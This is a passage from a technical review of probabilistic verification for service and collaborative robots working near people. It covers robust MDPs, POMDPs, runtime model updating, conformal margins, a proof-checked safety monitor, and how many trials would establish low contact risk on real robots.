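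In a larger model, a program has to find the worst probabilities in every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods, most of which extend value iteration by adding an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the least favourable probabilities in each round. This is easy when the probabilities are given as intervals, because the program can set each outcome's probability to its lower bound and then give the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first.

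For example, suppose PASS leads to delivery with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, a brushed sleeve with probability between 0.04 and 0.15, and a spill with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The lower bounds add up to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to distribute. Nature first raises the spill by 0.04 to its upper bound of 0.05, then the brush by the remaining 0.06 to 0.1. Delivery stays at 0.85. The brush cannot reach its upper bound of 0.15, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

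Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) proved in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* that a program can check PCTL formulas without deadlines on such models in polynomial time. With a deadline of k steps, the time also grows in proportion to k, because the transition probabilities may change at each step and the program must compute each step in turn. Their formulas must hold under every policy. To find a policy, they point to a method by Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), which handles an LTL formula inside a single probability bound. It applies robust value iteration to the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton to find the policy with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the formula.

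Puggelli and colleagues also found that small errors can have large effects. In one example, four computer processes toss coins to reach an agreement. If the coins are exactly fair, the guaranteed probability of agreement rises towards 0.5 as the designer raises a setting that makes the protocol run longer. If one process's coin may be biased by as little as 1%, the guaranteed probability soon falls as the setting rises. A designer who trusted the exact model would therefore have raised the setting and made the protocol worse. In their other example, a device must find a free network address before a deadline, and realistic uncertainty made the worst-case probability of failure up to about 15 times as high.

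Ranges can also cover errors introduced in building the model. *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete Time Stochastic Systems* uses them for the error from replacing continuous motion with a finite set of states, then refines the states to reduce that error.

### When the errors are linked

The usual methods assume the worst-case probabilities separately for each action in each state, which can make them too pessimistic. Suppose the chance that the person leaves is also uncertain, between 0.2 and 0.8 per step. In the worst case, the person is both slow to leave and easily bumped into, so the robot may pass with probability at most 2/27, or about 0.07. If the person actually leaves with probability 0.5, the robot's trips take 2.72 steps on average.

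Perhaps no such person exists. People wearing headphones might rarely leave but stand still, so that PASS causes contact with probability 0.05. People who notice the robot might leave with probability 0.8 but move about unpredictably, so that PASS causes contact with probability 0.15. If these are the only two kinds of people, the robot can pass with probability 8/33, or about 0.24, and still keep the probability of contact within 0.05 for both.

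A designer who knows about such links can write one MDP for each kind of person and require the policy to work in all of them. Suilen and colleagues call such a set of MDPs a multi-environment MDP. The models of passers-by and talkers from the second section form one. But in general, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard when the uncertainties are linked, whereas it takes polynomial time with separate intervals. The best policy may also need both memory and randomness, since the robot can learn during the trip which kind of person it has met.

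A range around one probability protects only against errors in that probability. The robot with q = 1/6 complies as long as the contact probability for PASS is at most 0.15. But if the household steps aside less often and the chance of leaving falls to 0.2, that robot's risk is 0.055 even when PASS is as safe as the original model assumed. The designer can put a range around every number, but then always waiting soon becomes the only compliant policy.

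### When the robot cannot see the state

So far, the robot's failure to notice somebody has been an error in the model. The designer can instead include that failure in the model, which then becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the robot can't observe the state directly. It receives observations, such as camera readings, whose probabilities depend on the state, and uses them to update a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

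Suppose the camera always reports a clear hallway correctly but also reports "clear" at 20% of looks when somebody is there. The robot knows that it starts behind a person. It waits one step, after which the person has left with probability 0.5, and the camera then reports "clear". The probability that the person is still there is

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

If the robot goes now, its contact risk is 1/6 × 0.1 + 5/6 × 0.01 = 0.025. If it waits for a second "clear" in a row, the probability that somebody is there falls to 1/56 and the risk falls to about 0.012, but the average trip lengthens from 2.67 to 3.86 steps.

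A good policy therefore depends on the belief, which can take infinitely many values. This makes exact synthesis far harder than in an ordinary MDP. Suilen and colleagues report that computing the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable when the task has no deadline. Even deciding whether the robot can reach its goal with probability 1 may take exponential time. Deciding whether it can meet a requirement with probability 1 is undecidable for requirements written as Rabin automata, which include LTL tasks that never end. Giving the POMDP's probabilities as ranges cannot make any of these problems easier.

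Checking a proposed robot is much simpler if its memory is finite. A robot that counts "clear" readings in a row needs to store only the count. The true state of the hallway is available to the checker, though not to the robot. The checker pairs that state with the count and solves linear equations as before, which gives the figure of 0.012. The designer can therefore prove that a simple rule complies without knowing whether it is the best one. The proof still depends on the 20% figure and on the readings being independent. If the camera misreads a dark coat every time, a second reading adds no information about its wearer.

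### Correcting the model while the robot works

A robot can also collect data as it works and check its policy again. To make this fast enough, the designer derives a formula for the risk beforehand, with the method described in the section on repair. For the hallway robot with q = 2/7 and a person who leaves with probability w per step, the formula is

contact risk = (0.2 + 0.05w)/(2 + 5w).

The robot only needs to estimate w and put it into the formula. The risk is 0.05 when w = 0.5 and 0.07 when w = 0.2.

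Zhao and colleagues use this approach for underwater robots that do jobs such as turning valves, and they estimate each probability as a range. The designer gives an initial range for the probability, say 0.4 to 0.6 for w, and a range for how many observations that estimate is worth, say 10 to 50. If people then leave at 10 of 20 looks, the data match the estimate and the range narrows to between 0.43 and 0.57. If they leave at only 2 of 20, the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.46. The conflict shows that the designer's estimate was unreliable, and the risk formula now gives up to 0.07, so the robot should switch to always waiting.

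The probability of a disaster has to be estimated separately, because a robot's records will normally contain no disasters. If one did happen, the engineers would redesign the robot and the old data would no longer apply. Ordinary estimates based on a clean record are therefore too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues use a conservative estimate instead, based on what can be rigorously inferred from a record without failures.

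*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* applies stored formulas to a robot that helps somebody put on a jacket. Its Markov chain has ten stages, including a possible snag, a snag that nobody has detected, a request for the person's help, an attempt by the robot to free the garment, and an aborted task. The robot updates each transition probability after k observations with

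estimate = c₀/(c₀ + k) × prior + k/(c₀ + k) × weighted frequency,

where c₀ is the number of observations that the prior is worth, and older observations have less weight in the frequency. If a requirement fails, for example because the probability of aborting exceeds 0.1, the robot slows down, presses less hard or stops.

In the hallway, suppose the prior for w is 0.5 and counts as much as ten observations. The person then leaves at five looks and stays at the next five. With equal weights, the estimate remains 0.5. If each observation counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate falls to 0.27 and the contact risk rises to 0.064, so the robot detects the new habit. But the ten observations then carry only about as much information as three, so the estimate will also fluctuate when nothing has changed.

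The evaluation consists of calculations over ranges of the parameters. They showed that reliable human help could make up for a robot that is poor at freeing the garment, and that a robot good at freeing it could make up for unreliable help. The low-level controller, which moves the arm, was tested in physical dressing trials but not formally verified. The updating has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

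The paper also illustrates how a stored formula can go wrong. For the probability of an undetected snag, it prints the simplified expression

(100p₃p₂ + 98p₂ − 99)/(88p₂ − 100),

where p₂ is the probability of detecting a possible snag and p₃ the probability of continuing to monitor it without acting. With p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0.5, this gives −1.64, which is not a probability. The paper restricts the expression to cases where 88p₂ − 100 is positive, but that would require p₂ to be greater than 1. Outside this range it cuts results off at 0 and 1, so a robot using the printed expression would read −1.64 as no risk at all. Before storing a formula, a designer should compare it with the output of an ordinary model checker for a few sets of values.

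A more basic difficulty is that the robot cannot count the snags its sensors miss. To learn how often this happens, it needs another source, such as the person's complaints or video reviewed later. Updating also comes late, so in the example with 20 looks, the robot runs a risk of around 0.07 while it gathers the evidence.

### Margins for bad predictions

Conformal methods measure how wrong past predictions were and leave a margin of that size, rather than estimating transition probabilities. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, from March 2026, combines this with a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the robot may close the distance to a person. In the experiments, the minimum distance is one metre. The robot predicts how people will move, computes a safety value for each steering command, and allows a command only if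 its value exceeds a margin λ.

The designer chooses λ using simulated encounters in which both the predicted and true safety values are known. The loss at each moment is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds λ, or 0 if it doesn't. The program picks the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss, plus a correction for the limited number of samples, at or below α = 0.01. A small neural network then learns to predict a suitable λ from the situation, so the robot leaves more room around people who are hard to predict.

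The theorem uses Markov's inequality to turn this average into a probability. If the average loss is at most α + β, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most (α + β)/ε. The term β measures how much the data change over time and is difficult to compute. Even if β is 0, a 99% guarantee with α = 0.01 requires adding ε = 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the margin, a hundred times the permitted average loss. This addition does not appear in the published algorithm for steering the robot.

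The guarantee also covers only one time step. A simulated encounter with one person lasts 80 steps of a tenth of a second each. If each step may fail with probability 0.01, the guarantee alone allows a failure in up to 80% of encounters. Lowering that to 5% would require a per-step limit of 0.05/80, or about 0.0006.

The measured results are much better than that. The table covers 500 simulated trips through crowds.

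| Safety filter | Trips with a collision | Trips that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| no allowance for prediction errors | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| margin adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adapted margin prevented more than nine in ten of the collisions and usually let the robot reach its destination, whereas the fixed margin mostly kept it from getting there. This is good evidence that the design works in simulation, but not that the 99% guarantee holds, and the authors acknowledge that the robot fell short of 99%. They also expect the method to perform worse if people behave differently from those in the data, who were recorded without a robot present.

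### A monitor with a proof

The simplest safeguard against an unreliable model is a monitor that watches the robot and stops it when something looks dangerous, but the monitor is itself a program that may contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, November 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, written and proved correct in Lean 4. Lean is both a programming language and a system for checking mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to the monitor's own code rather than to a separate description of it.

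The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anybody is present, and any emergency signal. It compares these with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels, each with a standard response.

| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| safe | continue |
| warning | reduce speed |
| danger | protective stop |
| emergency | emergency stop |

Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for all thresholds and readings. The monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe". It always chooses the least restrictive action that the policy permits. In seven test scenarios, the monitor responded as intended. For instance, it slowed a robot that was moving too fast at a safe distance and stopped one that was pressing too hard.

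These theorems concern what the monitor does with its readings. If the hallway camera, which misses people at 20% of looks, missed someone, the monitor would classify the hallway as safe and let the robot continue, and every theorem would still hold. The theorems cover all thresholds, so they would also hold with a stopping distance of zero. A more restrictive action is not always safer, either. If an arm is pinning somebody against a table, a protective stop may keep them pinned. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds and responses to whoever installs the monitor, and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors.

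The monitor adds a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. If a child runs out of a room the modeller forgot to include, a working distance sensor will still trigger a stop, though perhaps too late. The monitor has no model of people, so it gives no probability of contact, and somebody can still walk into a stopped robot.

### Hazards nobody put into the model

Ranges and updates mostly correct the probabilities of events that the modeller has listed. Suilen and colleagues define interval MDPs so that a transition either has a lower bound above zero or doesn't exist. If the model has no transition for the robot tripping over a cable, the analysis omits that fall, however wide the ranges are. Updating doesn't help either if the model has no state in which to record the fall.

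Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, go further by preparing several models in advance, each with its own safety proof. The models describe motion with differential equations. At first, the robot takes only actions that are safe in all of them. Monitors that are also proved correct compare observations with each model's predictions. The robot discards any model that the observations contradict, which leaves it freer to act. It may also choose actions that help tell the models apart. In the hallway, one model might rule out people stepping backwards and another might allow it. The robot would allow for backward steps until observations contradicted the second model.

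Using several candidate models keeps the robot from relying on a single wrong one, but the safety theorem still requires one of the candidates to be accurate. In every state, the robot must also have at least one action that is safe in all the remaining models, and this condition becomes harder to meet with each added model.

A designer can leave room for the hazards that remain. If the model is right whenever nothing unforeseen happens, then

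true contact risk ≤ contact risk in the model + probability of a surprise.

The robot that passes with probability 2/7 has no margin for surprises, because its risk in the model is already at the 0.05 limit. The one that passes with probability 0.2 has a risk of 0.04 and takes 2.33 steps, so it can meet the limit even with surprises on 1% of trips. To show with 95% confidence that surprises occur on at most 1% of trips, the designer would need 299 independent trips without one, in the kind of home where the robot will work. Somebody would also have to recognise every surprise, including those that ended harmlessly.

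This works for a limit of 0.05, but not for very small limits. For the limit of one scald in a million trips, the designer would need about three million trips without a surprise, even if the model's own risk were zero.

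## What has been shown on actual robots?

The direct way to test a model of a real building is to run the robot there many times and compare the results with the calculated probability. The clearest such comparison comes from a small maze at Boston University. *Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Wasniewski and colleagues, 2010) describes the maze, which has nine corridors and five intersections with movable foam walls, and a wheeled robot that steers through it with a laser range finder. The robot reads radio tags at every boundary between a corridor and an intersection, so it can always identify the region it is in.

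The robot has four low-level controllers. One follows a corridor, and the others turn left, turn right or go straight on at an intersection. They are unreliable, and the robot may miss a turn because its laser readings don't show the side road. The policy only decides which controller to use. As in the building with random doors, each state is a pair of neighbouring regions, which gives 34 states.

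The researchers obtained the transition probabilities by running each available controller 500 times in every state, in a simulator that reproduced the real robot's delays and sensor errors. They then measured four of these probability distributions, chosen at random, on the real robot and found no significant differences from the simulated ones.

Labels mark the regions as safe, relatively safe or unsafe, and some regions also have medical supplies. In the easier mission, the robot may pass through safe or relatively safe regions on its way to the destination:

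(safe ∨ relatively_safe) U destination.

In the harder one, it may use a relatively safe region only if supplies are available there:

(safe ∨ (relatively_safe ∧ supplies)) U destination.

The table also includes a mission in a larger building, from the follow-up paper by Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012), *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*. The section on logic discusses this mission, which has an inner limit of 0.5.

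| Mission | Calculated from the model | Frequency in 500 simulated runs | Frequency in 35 runs of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| small maze, harder mission | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| small maze, easier mission | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| larger building, nested formula | 0.152 | 0.118 | simulation only |

The real robot succeeded in 8 of 35 runs of the harder mission and 22 of 35 runs of the easier one. Both results agree well with the calculation, but with so few runs the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the true probabilities are wide, at 0.10 to 0.40 for the harder mission and 0.45 to 0.79 for the easier one.

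Lahijanian and colleagues concluded that the hardware results matched the simulation "with a minimum certainty of 0.95". This claim is too strong, because they tested for a difference, and a small experiment can easily miss one. If the robot's true success rate on the easier mission had been 0.5, an experiment of this size would have missed the difference from the simulation about six times in ten.

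The results from the larger building give some reason for caution, because a gap as large as that between 0.152 and 0.118 would arise by chance in only about one in 30 sets of 500 runs. Lahijanian and colleagues think the small discrepancies in their results probably arise because the robot's next move still depends slightly on more of its past than the model records.

A proven guarantee can still be weak. The robot fails the harder mission more than three times in four, and the calculation proves that no other choice of controllers would do better in the model. Raising the probability of success above 0.227 would require controllers that turn more reliably. Those controllers also handle obstacle avoidance and emergency stops, so the proof doesn't cover these separately. The model contains no people, and "unsafe" is only a label on a region.

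### Months in an office

*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes the planner that chose routes and tasks for the robots in STRANDS, a European research project on long-running service robots. The planner ran for up to four months at a time in occupied buildings, including offices and a care home in Vienna.

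The robot has a map of useful locations and the connections between them. Whenever it uses a connection, it records whether it got through and how long it took. A program uses these records to predict each connection's probability of success and travel time at a given time of day, and the predictions become the probabilities and costs in the MDP. The formal method again governs the high-level choices, while separate navigation software moves the robot and avoids obstacles.

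In the model described in the slides for Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues' *Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots*, the robot is more likely to finish a task without a navigation failure when more people are likely to be in the office. This is because a stuck robot can ask them for help, and the researchers don't count such requests as failures. This makes sense for planning deliveries, but the robot could have a higher success rate at busy times even if it bumped into people more often then.

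The largest site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, with an area of more than 2,000 square metres, 94 mapped locations and four doors that somebody had to hold open for the robot. The robot collects an object from a sender, takes it to a receiver, and brings it back if the receiver doesn't take it. It then drives to one of several final locations, because a robot that simply stays beside a person after the exchange is awkward. This is a small piece of appropriate behaviour written into the formula:

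F ((retrieved = 0 ∨ delivered = 1 ∨ returned = 1) ∧ F final).

Here "retrieved = 0" means that the sender didn't hand over an object in time, so a trip with an empty basket satisfies the formula. If 30% of senders forgot to come, the robot could satisfy the formula on every trip and still complete at most 70% of the requested deliveries.

The model has 10,976 states. Building it, solving it and converting the policy into a form the robot can execute takes less than seven seconds, so the robot can make a new plan for the current time of day. The deployments are good evidence that such a planner can run on a working robot for months. They are weaker evidence that its guarantees are accurate, because Lacerda and colleagues do not compare predicted and observed success rates for the delivery task.

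The reported success probability of 0.729 is for another task, in a mock-up of six rooms. The robot has to visit three of them, and each door is open with probability 0.9, so it succeeds with probability 0.9³. It takes a detour because the direct route has a 0.2 chance of leaving it in front of a fire exit, which it must avoid. If it finds a door closed, it still visits the remaining rooms.

A long deployment could supply the missing comparison if the robot recorded its predicted probability of success before each trip and the outcome afterwards. If the model is accurate, 400 independent trips with a prediction of 0.9 should produce between about 348 and 372 successes 95% of the time. Fewer successes would suggest that the model overestimates the chance of success, and the engineers could look for the connections responsible.

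*Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, addresses a related problem using a care home that exists only as a model. The robot must offer water to staff in three offices before a deadline, and it can entertain patients or staff if there is time. Crossing one stretch of the central area takes 15 seconds with probability 0.8, or 90 seconds with probability 0.2 because of the crowd. The model includes delays caused by people but not collisions with them.

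The authors wrote these probabilities by hand and tested the algorithm, which removes actions unlikely to be useful before it adds the clock to the model. In one case, removing those actions cut the model from 21.4 million states to about 396,000 and kept 99.6% of the achievable reward from the optional activities. The probability of meeting the deadline is exact for the invented care home, but a real care home would need its own measurements.

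### A humanoid's arm and a factory cell

*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*, the iCub reaching study mentioned in the section on repair, focuses more on collisions. The humanoid robot learned in a simulator, where failed attempts could not damage it, and the researchers report that automatic repair was highly effective in bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour. The bound is calculated rather than measured, and the obstacles were objects, not people.

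In *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, Pathak, Pulina and colleagues designed the iCub's low-level arm movements by hand, basing them on human arm movements. The learned policy chooses among these movements, and the researchers could check only these choices against the PCTL formula. If the hand strikes something halfway through a movement, the checker can account for it only if the model includes the collision in that movement's outcome.

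Dividing the arm's whole range of motion into small cells would not solve the problem, because there would be too many cells. An arm with seven joints has ten million possible postures if each joint has ten positions, and 1.28 billion if each has 20. Pathak and colleagues suggest learning methods that split the state space only where the robot's experience shows that a distinction matters. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella later compared PRISM with two other model checkers on real and simulated robots that navigate, handle objects and reach (*Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies*, 2016).

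*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) presents a method for building a safety controller for a manufacturing cell that workers and robots share. A tool called YAP turns a structured description of the risks to people into an MDP, and PRISM finds a policy that keeps risk and severity within upper limits. The resulting controller supervises the robot but does not plan its work. It switches between safety modes and selects responses to hazards, such as slowing the robot when somebody comes near.

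Engineers have to translate PRISM's output, a mathematical object, into a program before they can try it in a simulated copy of the cell or in a physical replica. The method's developers point out that somebody must also verify this translation. In the hallway example, suppose the designer has proved that a robot that waits up to twice and then passes has a contact risk of 0.0325. If a programmer starts the counter at one instead of zero, the robot waits only once and its risk rises to 0.055. This violates the bound of 0.05, even though the proof is correct.

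*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) proposes catching such errors by systematically testing the generated code. A test suite is usually called complete if it accepts every correct program and rejects every faulty one within a stated class of faults. For the hallway robot, the tester could feed the program three "occupied" readings in a row and check that it outputs WAIT, WAIT, PASS. The faulty program would output WAIT, PASS and fail at the second reading.

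Such tests don't require people or a hallway, and they can be exhaustive because the supervisor has few states. They establish that the program does what the model's policy does. Whether the risk is acceptable still depends on the probabilities, which Gleirscher and Peleska say must err on the safe side. Standards for safety-critical systems also generally require testing before they enter service, so a designer could not rely on the proof alone.

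### How many trials would be enough?

The success rates in the Boston maze were between 0.2 and 0.7, where a few dozen runs give at least a rough comparison. Contact with people should be much rarer, and a rare event needs far more trials. If nobody sees a failure in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit p on its probability satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n is roughly 3/p.

For p = 0.001, this gives the 2,995 trials calculated for animals. Thirty-five trips without contact would support a limit of only 0.08, which is too high to establish even the hallway's bound of 0.05.

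At six minutes per trip, 2,995 trials take about 300 hours, or 37 eight-hour working days, which is feasible for a company with a single robot. For the limit of 0.000014 per trip, the same robot would need more than seven years of eight-hour days.

A robot that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true contact risk is 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a contact. At a true risk of 0.0001, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer therefore needs a robot much safer than the limit, or a longer trial that allows some contacts.

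The same holds for the hallway policies. The robot that always waits has a risk of 0.01 and about a 76% chance of succeeding in a 93-trip test that allows one contact. The robot that passes with probability 0.2 has a risk of 0.04, and the designer would need roughly 2,700 trips for an 80% chance of showing that its risk is below 0.05. The optimal policy has a risk of exactly 0.05, so it would fail 19 in 20 such tests, however long they lasted. A designer who intends to confirm a policy on hardware should leave a margin for this reason too.

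A model can reduce the number of trials needed if the designer tests its parts separately. Suppose contact happens only when someone steps into the robot's path and it fails to brake. If nobody steps into its path in 299 observed trips, the probability of that event is at most 0.01, with 95% confidence. If the robot brakes in all of 2,995 staged tests with a dummy, the probability of a braking failure is at most 0.001, also with 95% confidence. If each trip includes at most one such encounter, the probability of contact per trip is then at most 0.00001, with at least 90% confidence because either limit may be wrong. Testing whole trips instead would take about 300,000 trips without contact to support the same limit with 95% confidence.

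The saving depends on having counted every cause of failure and on the dummy being at least as hard to detect as a real person. If people also walk into the robot from the side, or if a child is harder to detect than the dummy, the product is too low. Lahijanian and colleagues similarly measured single moves and calculated the result for whole missions, then also ran whole missions. Those runs can reveal a cause of failure missing from the calculation, which tests of the separate parts cannot do.

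### Have the experiments tested contact with people?

Most demonstrations on actual robots have avoided the question of harm to people. The Boston robot drove through an empty maze, and the iCub's task was to avoid objects. The STRANDS robots met people every day, but the formula for their delivery task includes people only as senders and receivers. The manufacturing work comes closest to addressing the question because it models harm to people directly. Robot-assisted dressing requires touching a person, but its physical trials covered only the low-level controller, which was not verified.

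This gap exists because nobody should let a robot collide with volunteers a hundred times to measure a probability, and a robot safe enough to work among people produces very little data on contact. Researchers can count close approaches instead. If one close approach in 50 ends in contact, a limit of 0.001 on contact corresponds to a limit of 0.05 on close approaches, and 59 trips without a close approach would be enough. But researchers would have to establish the one-in-50 figure, which may change with the robot's speed or the people it meets.

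Close approaches can also carry more information than a simple count. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to quantities that vary continuously. A designer could require the robot to stay at least half a metre from everyone for a minute:

G[0,60] (distance ≥ 0.5).

Such a formula has a robustness value as well as a truth value. The robustness value measures how far the run was from violating the formula. If the limit is 0.5 metres, a closest approach of 0.62 metres gives a value of 0.12, and one of 0.45 metres gives −0.05. Two robots with no violations in 50 runs can therefore have very different robustness values, because one may have kept a wide margin while the other came within a centimetre of the limit each time.

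### Robots driven by large networks

These measurements matter even more for vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Unlike the planners in the Boston maze and the STRANDS buildings, these models don't work from a finite table of states. Manganaris and colleagues list further obstacles to trusting learned policies: the policies are hard to interpret, they often do badly in situations unlike their training data, and small deliberate changes to their input can cause errors.

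Formal methods can still verify part of such a robot's control system. A verified planner could choose which room the robot enters and leave the movements to the network. A filter between the network and the motors could enforce P≥1 [G (near_person → slow)] by capping the speed whenever a sensor detects somebody nearby. The proof would cover the filter, provided the sensor works, but the network could still do something slow and inappropriate, such as taking a cup out of somebody's hand.

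Two kinds of test can be applied to the robot as a whole without a model of the network. One is falsification, in which a program searches for situations that make the robot violate the formula. It is good at finding faults, but finding none does not guarantee that there are none. The other is a trial with a fixed policy and enough independent runs, which gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence. An updated network is a new policy, so a company that released a new version every month would need 300 hours of trials for each one to keep supporting a limit of 0.001.
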